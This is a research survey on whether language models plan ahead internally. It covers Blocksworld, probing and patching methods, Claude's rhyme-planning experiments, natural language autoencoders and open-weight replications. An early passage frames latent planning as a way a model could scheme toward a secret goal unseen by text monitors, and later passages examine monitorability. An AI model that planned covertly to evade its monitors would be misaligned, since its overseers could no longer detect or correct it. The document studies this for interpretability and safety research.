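# Evidence that language-model agents plan toward outcomes using internal world models

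## What would count as planning toward outcomes, and how it is tested

A language model is a neural network trained to predict which word is likely to come next in a text. An agent is a program that lets such a model act by passing its output to a web browser, code editor or game, returning the result to the model as more text, and repeating. Agents now carry out long tasks this way, and many appear to plan, but it is less clear how they choose their actions. An agent might predict the result of each possible action and take the one with the best predicted result. Or it might follow habits learned in training, without predicting results, and still do the right thing nearly every time.

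The difference matters for safety because an agent that selects actions by their outcomes can reach a goal in ways nobody intended. If the planning happens inside the network and never appears in its text, people who monitor the text will miss it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) write in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model could use such planning to scheme, or work toward a secret goal, without alerting its monitors.

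### A planning problem with three blocks

In Blocksworld, which planning researchers have worked on for half a century, a robot hand moves cubes around a table one at a time. In the example used here, block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, call this problem Sussman's anomaly, after the computer scientist who popularised it. It became famous because a planner that completes either half of the goal without considering the other has to undo its work.

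PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard notation for such problems. It describes a state as a list of facts. Here the starting facts are `(on c a)`, `(ontable a)`, `(ontable b)`, `(clear c)`, `(clear b)` and `(handempty)`, where "clear" means nothing is on top of the block. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the hand can carry it out, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. The four actions below come from the version in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems of this kind.

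| Action | Preconditions | Facts it adds | Facts it deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty |
| put-down x | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

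A plan is correct if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal facts hold at the end.

One way to solve the problem is to predict where each action leads. Only two actions are legal at the start: lift B from the table, or lift C off A. Lifting C first leads to a route of six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. If the hand lifts B first, it can then put B on C, which makes half the goal true but leaves A at the bottom of the pile. The hand then has to take the pile apart, and the whole route takes ten actions. The problem has only 22 possible states, so a program can check every route and confirm that none is shorter than six actions.

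The other way is to memorise the rule of putting everything on the table and then building the tower from the bottom up. This rule produces the same six actions in the same order, and you can apply it without considering what would happen if the hand lifted B first. Gupta and Nau show that the rule yields a valid plan for every solvable problem in the basic version of Blocksworld, with at most two moves per block, where a move here is one lift and one placement. They also prove that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for all large cases.

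A correct plan is not enough to show how the planner found it, so a tester has to change the problem. Suppose the goal is to stack A on B on C, and B already sits on C with A beside them. Search finds the two actions that finish the tower, while a fixed rule of putting every block on the table before building takes six, because it removes B and then puts it back. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) adds a limit on the number of stacks the table can hold. If the table has fewer places than there are blocks, the rule fails because it cannot put every block on the table. Neither test is conclusive, because a longer list of rules could cover these cases too, but both make habit a more complicated explanation.

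### The formal version, and the contrast with habit

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe such problems with four quantities: states, the actions available in each state, the transitions that actions bring about, and utilities, which measure how good or bad a state is. A policy is a choice of action for every state. The best policy collects the most utility over the long run. In symbols, the value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

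Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, R is the immediate reward or penalty, and V(s′) is the value of acting as well as possible from s′ onward. The sum runs over all possible next states. The planner takes the action with the highest Q.

In Blocksworld every action has one certain result, so the probabilities are all 1. Suppose finishing the tower scores 100 points and each action subtracts 1. Lifting C off A then has a value of 94, because the best route that starts with it takes six actions. Lifting B has a value of 92, because the best continuation is to put B back and then take the six-action route, which makes eight actions in all.

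The term P is the world model, which represents how a situation changes when an agent takes an action. A model-based agent uses it at the moment of choice to work out the 94 and the 92. A model-free agent doesn't need it. It can learn the two numbers through trial and error, store them, and look them up when it next meets the same state. Both agents lift C, but the model-based one needs more computation when it chooses, because it works out the numbers instead of recalling them. This computation grows quickly with the number of decisions. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that N decisions with K options each make K to the power N possible sequences.

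Model-based and model-free agents behave differently when the goal changes. Suppose that having B on C is now worth 100, wherever A is. The value of lifting B rises to 98 and the value of lifting C to 96, so a model-based agent switches to lifting B at once. A model-free agent still has the old values, 94 for lifting C and 92 for lifting B, so it keeps lifting C until new experience changes them.

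Psychologists' standard test of habit relies on this difference. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpalatable, and watch whether the rat still presses when no food arrives. If it presses less, its behaviour depended on the current value of the food, and if it carries on as before, the behaviour was a habit. For Dolan and Dayan, goal-directed behaviour must reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the outcome must be desirable at the moment of choice. They also describe a test of that knowledge, in which food starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses, making pressing pointless. Whether a person passes can depend on how much training they have had. In one experiment they review, lightly trained people stopped working for a food that had lost its value, but heavily trained people did not.

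Even careful behavioural experiments can fail to show whether a subject is planning. In one common task, people make two choices in a row. Each possible first choice usually leads to one set of options for the second, and occasionally to another. When a reward follows one of the rare transitions, a model-free learner repeats its first choice because a reward followed it. A model-based learner switches, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the rewarded options. People show a mixture of the two patterns. But Kuperwajs and colleagues report that more sophisticated model-free learning could produce the pattern that looks model-based, and that planning with wrong assumptions about the task could produce the one that looks model-free. With neural networks, researchers can also examine the system's internal workings.

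### From look-ahead to consequentialist planning

People use the word "planning" for several things, and much of the disagreement about language models comes from sliding between them.

Look-ahead means representing a future step and using it to choose the present one. A network that puts C on the table because it already represents the later step of putting B on top of C is looking ahead, even if it never represents any other course of action. In search, a system generates several possible courses of action, evaluates them and keeps the best. Research on a chess-playing network illustrates the difference. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network represents future moves along the best line of play. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), offers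 evidence that the same network also considers alternative lines.

Consequentialist planning means choosing actions because of their predicted outcomes and the value placed on those outcomes. Neither search nor look-ahead guarantees it. A program that drafts ten endings for a story and keeps the most fluent one is searching, but it scores the text, not the effects the text would have. When a network looks ahead, it can represent an upcoming word simply because similar texts tend to continue with it.

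Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a useful standard in their study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For them an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts. They do not demand a separate component labelled "world model", only that the agent predict consequences somehow. That seems right for language models, in which no engineer ever installed such a component. It also leaves a gap, because an agent could satisfy all three conditions while its goal stayed fixed for life, and nobody would learn whether a change in what it values changes what it does. Adding the rat experimenters' concern with value gives four questions to put to every piece of evidence:

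1. Does the system represent a future outcome?
2. Does that representation cause the earlier steps?
3. Does the system predict the results of alternative actions and compare them?
4. Does its choice follow the value placed on outcomes?

A yes to the first two questions counts as look-ahead, but consequentialist planning requires a yes to all four. The answers can differ between tasks for the same model, so a verdict on "whether language models plan" usually applies to only one task.

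### Where the planning can sit

Planning in a language-model system can happen in three places. Latent planning happens in the network's internal computations and leaves no written trace. Written-out planning happens in text the model generates, such as the reasoning that many current models produce before they answer. In scaffolded planning, a program around the model calls it to propose actions, predict results or score them, and the program then chooses an action.

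Planning is latent if it happens inside the network, and learned if the ability came from training. A model trained to write out its options and weigh them has learned to plan, but its planning is not latent, because anyone can read it. Systems also often combine learned and programmed parts. MuZero, a game-playing system, runs a search procedure written by programmers on a model of the game that it learned. The chess engine Leela also combines a network with a programmed search, which plays through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues removed that search and studied the network alone, so any look-ahead they found had to be both learned and latent.

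An agent may compare alternatives only because its scaffold makes it list three and choose one. The comparison is real, but it comes from the scaffold, so the same model may not make it in a different scaffold.

### How researchers look inside a network

Latent planning is the hardest kind of planning to test for, and the tests require some knowledge of how a language model works. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second component, the MLP, transforms the information at each token separately. The numbers the layers compute, called activations, vary with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the network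 scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, which the software adds to the text before the next run.

Attention lets activations at one token affect the output many tokens later, which makes a latent plan possible even though the network has no separate private memory. For example, something the network computes at the end of a poem's first line remains available while it produces the second.

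A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued much of what activations contain. Researchers tested, for instance, whether they could extract syntactic categories or sentence length. A probe can mislead if it computes the information itself instead of reading it from the activations. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by training matching probes on the raw Sokoban board. If those probes had done as well as the ones trained on activations, the success would have shown nothing about the network.

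In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations and observe the effect on its output. Patching, one kind of intervention, copies in activations from another run. Jenner and colleagues ran a chess network on a position and on a slightly altered version with a different best move, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's preferred move changed sharply, the activations for that square had held information the network needed. They looked for small alterations that had a large effect on this network but little effect on a weaker one, since a change that fools both may only disturb shallow pattern-matching. Steering is a cruder intervention in which the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations to strengthen a concept, or subtracts it to suppress one.

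Both methods work better when researchers change meaningful units. Individual neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often train an auxiliary network to extract features, which are interpretable units of activity, such as one that is active for the word "rabbit". One type of auxiliary network, the transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of an MLP from the same input while keeping almost all of its own units at zero. Hanna and Ameisen label a feature based on the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. The label is a guess until they test it by setting the feature to zero and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

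### Why reading a future token does not prove planning

Hanna and Ameisen argue that a model has not necessarily planned a word just because a probe can predict it from the model's activations ten tokens earlier. Their example is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Once it reaches 4, a probe can predict the coming 10 without error, because 10 is always three steps later. But the model is not working toward 10. It outputs 6 because 4 came before. Plenty of other text is predictable in this way, though less perfectly. They direct the argument at earlier studies, including one that equated planning with a probe's success at predicting properties of a story from a model's activations before the model had written any of it.

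A network may also contain information it never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, when the prompt tells the model to judge factual statements deceptively. The paper ranked the model's features twice, by how closely each one aligns with what the probe reads and by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer is to it. The top hundred of each list had only twelve features in common. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing an equal number found only on the probe's list flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. This is one task at one layer of one model, so the exact figures will not carry over to other cases, but the gap is wide enough that a probing result alone is weak evidence that a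 model uses the information.

Probing and patching can disagree in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network's input that show the objects, but patching there no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, patching flipped the answer although probes recovered little. Patching shows that a location matters but not what information it carries. A convincing case needs both methods to agree. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses different terms for what the two methods can establish. Probing can establish only a "planning-compatible" representation. Patching is needed to establish a planning site, a token position where the representation of a future word has its causal effect.

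Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. Forward planning requires the model to represent a token or concept more than one token ahead, and that representation must cause the model to produce it. Backward planning requires the same representation to shape the text before the planned word, so that the text leads up to it. In their example "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" by the time it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. This would meet the first condition but not the second, because "is" would have come next whatever the capital was. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", however, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has not yet produced. The best-known candidate for meeting both conditions over a longer stretch of text is the finding that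 Claude, Anthropic's language model, can choose a rhyme before it writes the line.

The 0, 2, 4, 6 model does not meet this definition. Intervening on its representation of the current number would change every later number, but only because each number determines the next. No representation of 10 influences the 6 and the 8 that come before it.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar pair of conditions into a procedure that can run over many prompts. Their method looks for a feature that promotes a future token (the target), suppresses that feature at an early position, and lets the model continue. They count a case as planning only if the suppression changes the next token, changes at least one token between there and the target, and removes the target itself. If the feature matters only just before the target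 appears, they call it improvisation. They exclude cases where the target already occurs in the prompt, because the model may be attending to that earlier word instead of planning. They also exclude cases where the suppression reduces the output to nonsense, because the target is then missing only as a result of the general disruption.

Passing these tests answers the questions about representation and cause, but not those about alternatives and value. A model can write "an" because "accountant" is coming without having considered "bookkeeper" or having a real preference between them. To show that the model compares options, a researcher would have to find the rejected option inside the network, along with a prediction of where it would lead, and then show that changing the prediction changes the choice. To show that value matters, the researcher would leave the predictions alone, change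 only how good the outcome is, and check whether the model switches its choice, as a hungry rat does when its food goes bad.

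## Claude choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, chooses a rhyme. Asked for a rhyming couplet and given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written a sensible line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or picked "rabbit" first and written a line that led there.

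The team set out to show that Claude did not plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research. They expected to find two separate influences on the last word, one for rhyme and one for sense.

### How an attribution graph is made

Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others while the model produced one token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the transcoders described earlier. Each of its features reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which only a hundred or so were typically active at any one token.

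The researchers then replaced the MLPs with the transcoder. The resulting "replacement model" approximates the original using parts that people can label. In tests on a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the prompts.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add error nodes that correct the transcoder's error at each point, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, but it could still reach that output by a different mechanism.

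With attention held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes simple arithmetic. The strength of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the first feature's activation, and w(s → t) is the weight that connects it to the second. If a rhyme feature had an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to the "rabbit" feature, it would contribute 1.5 to that feature's input. The total input is the sum of the contributions from all incoming arrows, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

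A full graph can contain millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it by working back from the output. The program typically keeps a tenth of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Researchers then group and label the remaining nodes by hand, which took a few hours per prompt when Anthropic described the work.

Nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no incoming arrows, so any path traced back to one stops there. Because attention is fixed, the graph also doesn't show why information moved from one token to another, only what information moved.

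### From the sound of "it" to the word "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues traced the influences on "rabbit" backwards and found that an important part of the path ran through the newline token at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second.

The path starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active there activate others for rhyming with sounds like "eet", "it" and "et". Those activate features at the newline for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then activate features at the end of the second line that promote saying "rabbit", which raise the probability of that word.

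All of this describes the replacement model. To find out whether Claude works the same way, the team had to intervene on Claude.

### What happened when researchers changed the plan

When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the newline, Claude wrote a new line that ended in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature they had found in another poem, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

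To test whether the position mattered, they also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at each token separately. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline, several words before the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) explains why the exact position is important. An effect confined to the token just before the rhyme would fit improvisation equally well, because a feature injected there can push its word straight into the output.

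This test has weak points. Jacopin, who found no newline effect in four small open-weight models, notes that the original result comes from a single poem and that the paper doesn't report the steering strength. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are also active only at the newline, so suppressing them elsewhere could hardly have had an effect, and the informative result is that adding "green" elsewhere had none.

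Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, for the word "like", to see whether the planned word shapes the rest of the line. In this graph, the same "rabbit" features fed a group of features that become active before comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude switched to a transition that suited "habit". So the planned word was already affecting the text three words before Claude wrote it, which is what Hanna and Ameisen require for backward planning.

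The team then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and without injection Claude's second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." One of the published successes ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

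Injecting "green" usually put that word at the end of the line. A change of topic, such as a turn towards meadows, would not by itself explain that position.

The 70 per cent figure measures how Claude responds to a word that researchers have inserted, not how often Claude plans one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They offer two explanations, which their data cannot distinguish: the transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or Claude may not always plan.

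"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" acknowledges that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published cases come from those successes. Each graph also covers only one prompt. A joint review of attempts to replicate the method, with Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath among its contributors, describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. The couplet is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but much weaker evidence about how it usually writes verse.

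### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the couplet with a newer model and a different tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes the system they trained to translate an activation into English and the English back into an activation.

The system consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the slot where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five snippets of text about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the average squared distance between the two as small as possible:

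‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's text, and AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from z. The reconstructor learns to predict h by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement and gets a higher reward when AR(z) is closer to h.

That formula does not require readable English, and a verbalizer without preparation wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and write down what a language model would have to be "thinking about" where each one stopped. They trained both copies on these notes, then added a penalty to keep the verbalizer from drifting far from their style. The reconstructions captured 30 to 40 per cent of the variation among activations after this first stage, and 60 to 80 per cent after full training.

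When applied to the newline after "grab it", the verbalizer repeatedly described a verse that would end in "rabbit", and it also mentioned "habit". This alone is weak evidence that the activation encoded "rabbit", because the verbalizer is a full language model that can complete couplets, and its training notes were largely about what comes next. It might have inferred "rabbit" from an activation that encoded only a carrot and a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a verbalizer could infer things the activation does not contain.

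The researchers tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", then ran both the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They subtracted one result from the other to get a direction representing the edit, and added it to Claude's activations at the newline only. In their example, the line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

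They report that the steering works about half the time. At higher strengths "rabbit" disappears, and "mouse" and "house" become the most common endings, about equally often. But fewer than 80 per cent of the completions end in either word, because some are partly incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its line.

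They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the translation may preserve only part of it. Results from other models make the first explanation plausible. The same whole-activation replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku when the autoencoder was at the layer where the earlier team had located the planning. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that in the open model Qwen3-8B, activations from earlier layers sometimes revealed a hidden word more reliably than those from the layer their autoencoder had trained on.

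The mouse experiment is also weaker evidence of backward planning than the Haiku experiments. The printed example keeps "His hunger was like a" and changes only the last two words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the edit might have promoted any completion containing "mouse". They address this concern with a separate experiment on unspoken reasoning about grading, in which the model did not go on to write the edited words, but that experiment does not rule out the same explanation for the poetry result.

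### Invented details in the descriptions

The verbalizer's descriptions also include invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example from this couplet, where the description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that does not appear in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and did not become less common with training. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. By these standards, "rabbit" is one of the more reliable claims, because it is the theme of the description. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model had read, and a transcript can't confirm that a model is "planning" something.

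Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training makes this problem hard to avoid. The reconstructor needs enough information to pick out the right activation, and a description can provide that while being wrong about what the activation does. In their hypothetical example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to recover the activation, the description earns the same reward whether the second part is true or false.

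Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found a result that supports them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, and that Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

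A verbalizer's checkable claims became substantially more accurate when Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. But claims about the model's own processing remain unchecked, so the steering result is stronger evidence about the couplet than anything the verbalizer wrote.

### Two candidates without a visible comparison

Claude 3.5 Haiku shows look-ahead because it represents the end of a line before beginning it, and that representation affects both the last word and the words leading up to it. For Opus 4.6, there is fair evidence that the representation exists and influences the ending, but little evidence that it shapes the rest of the line.

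Lindsey and colleagues go further, writing that the model is considering multiple alternatives and that models use representations of their goals to select "goal-maximizing behavior". Two candidates are certainly active at once, and "habit" replaces "rabbit" when "rabbit" is removed. But the same result would occur if the model simply used the most strongly activated word. Suppose the sound of "it" activates every matching word, and the mention of a carrot further activates "rabbit". Removing "rabbit" would then leave "habit" as the most active word, and the network would not need to predict what kind of line each word would lead to.

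No experiment on the couplet has found that Claude predicts how well a line ending in "habit" would turn out, or that altering such a prediction changes its choice of rhyme.

The "green" lines are weak evidence that Claude does not compare candidate words by where they lead. "Green" does not rhyme with "grab it", yet Claude wrote towards it. A model that made this comparison might have rejected "green" for spoiling the rhyme, although a strong enough injection could overwhelm such a check. The graphs could also easily have missed a comparison, since it might be in the error nodes or in the choice of where to attend.

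There is even less evidence that Claude chooses the word by evaluating the outcome. The closest experiment injected features for a different rhyme scheme, which changed the likely last word and showed that the choice depends on the sound required. But the rhyme features help activate the candidate words, much as a cue triggers a habit, so changing them is not the same as making an outcome better or worse. A closer match to the rat experiments would keep the sound and make "rabbit" a bad ending, for instance by telling Claude that the poem must not mention animals. If "rabbit" still became active at the newline and Claude then rejected it because it would break that rule, that would suggest evaluation. If it never became active, the instruction might only have changed which words became active.

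### Whether a word counts as an outcome

In Blocksworld, stacking A on B is an action and the finished tower is an outcome. "Rabbit" looks more like an action than an outcome, because Claude writes the word itself, without depending on anything in the outside world. When a coding agent tries to make a test pass, the result depends on how the program behaves when it runs. To choose its edits by their results, the agent has to predict something it does not directly control.

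You could reply that for a language model the text is the world. Each word Claude writes limits what can sensibly follow. For example, "habit" is hard to fit in after "His hunger was like a". Choosing "like" because it leaves room for "rabbit" uses some knowledge of how earlier words limit later ones, and that could count as a very small world model. I think this reply is partly right, which is why the couplet belongs in the discussion.

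This reply has limited force, though, because Claude has unusually direct control over this world, where whatever word it writes is the word that appears. It can finish the couplet without predicting how a reader, a file system or an opponent will respond. The experiments also don't suggest that Claude chose "rabbit" for its effect on anyone. The word is a likely ending for a comic couplet about a carrot, and a network trained to predict text would favour it for that reason alone.

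## Whether open-weight models plan ahead in the same way

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude's activations, so other researchers have looked for the same effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. Most of this work uses the Qwen models from Alibaba, Gemma from Google and Llama from Meta. Each family comes in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or weights, so a 14B model has 14 billion parameters. Comparing sizes within a family can also show whether planning appears as models grow, which the Claude experiments could not.

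### Writing "an" because "accountant" is coming

Hanna and Ameisen began with a much easier task than writing a couplet. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked whether the next token was "a" or "an". The correct article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. Of their 458 examples, 353 need "a", so a model that always writes "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time. They therefore report recall separately for each article, which is the share of cases needing that article in which the model wrote it.

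Every model had a recall above 80 per cent for "a", but recall for "an" depended on model size. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80 per cent of them.

A related task shows that small models don't fail simply because they can't find the answer. The prompt gives the starting number of animals and how many left, and the model has to continue with "is 1" or "are 3". The smallest models gave the right number whichever verb the researchers supplied, even when this produced sentences like "now there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but its result did not affect the verb.

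In the 14B model, attribution graphs showed that a feature for "accountant" was already active at the word "is" and fed other features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested these planning features by setting them to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplying them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. When "an" was correct, zeroing the features made it less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. This suggests that the smaller models have a weaker version of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because the models write "a" by default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

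A simpler possible explanation for these results is that the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, while some other part of the network promotes both articles. The model would then get the article right without any step that determines which one the noun needs. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again but froze all the others, which blocks any effect that passes through a later feature. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the useful effect therefore runs through intermediate features, such as the ones that promote "an".

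Hanna and Ameisen respond to another possible objection, that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and so doesn't need to plan. They say the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is a much less plausible unit.

The mechanism does not carry over to every kind of grammatical agreement. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", recall for "la" never passed 60 per cent, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. The results were stronger in Chinese, where a noun determines which measure word comes before it, roughly as "bread" takes "loaf" in English. When the researchers swapped planning features between ten sentences, the measure word changed to match in up to 52 per cent of cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan one common task at a time.

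The a/an task is good evidence of look-ahead, but only over a distance of one word.

### Couplets in Qwen

Rhyming requires a model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen-3 models complete the couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme in about 60 per cent of cases and a matching vowel in about 80 per cent.

The attribution graphs suggest that these models mostly handle the rhyme near the end of the line. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", with little sign of planning when it started the line. Near the end, features that mark an approaching line break directed attention back to the end of the first line. This carried the "-ayed" sound forward, which led to "laid".

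Still, the rhyme sound can influence the line earlier than that. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features and strengthened those for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Words in the middle of that line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

For backward planning, those changes also have to lead up to the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when finishing that line, but it did so about equally often for both. The test could understate the effect, because strong steering may produce the rhyme whatever the line says, but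 it gives no evidence that the model had built the line around its ending.

The researchers did find planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word was active a few tokens before that word and seemed to set up a phrase containing it, such as "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in unrelated children's stories, models sometimes wrote phrases like "had a recurring dream", in which the earlier words prepare for the planned one. But in the 14B model, only about 10 per cent of outputs contained the planned word, made sense and adapted the preceding text to fit it.

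### Where the rhyme information has its effect

The original Claude experiment changed the activations at the newline between the two rhyming lines. A newline has no sound of its own, so if this changes the rhyme, the network must have moved information about the rhyme to that token before writing the second line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for this kind of planning in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the second line's last word, which came on average eight tokens after the newline. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline did clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew steadily with size, from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8B, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

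The researchers then took pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as a first line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and one ending in "a sudden sense of fear", and patched the activations at the newline from one prompt into the other. They counted how often the model's next line rhymed with the substituted word.

In Gemma-3-27B this worked up to 63 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78. The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. Patching the last word of the first line worked in the model's early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where patching the newline began to work, because the information had moved from that word to the newline.

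No other model showed anything similar. When Ma and Rui patched every layer at once, they got these results for the largest model of each family:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the other eleven models, patching the newline produced the new rhyme at most 7 per cent of the time. So although a probe can read rhyme information at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, these models get the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The probes may have detected information that attention copied to the newline but that later computation did not use.

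Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mismatch in stories. Probes at the last token of a prompt could predict fairly well which animal Qwen-3 8B would introduce in the next sentence. But when the researchers patched in activations from another prompt at that token, the models they tested wrote the other prompt's animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

To find out how information about the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui looked at attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. First they ran the original prompt with only the activations at the last word replaced, and recorded what each head wrote to the newline. Then they ran the original prompt again, this time replacing only the outputs of a few chosen heads with the recorded ones. Five heads were enough to produce the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, which is 90 per cent of the effect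 of replacing everything at the newline. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

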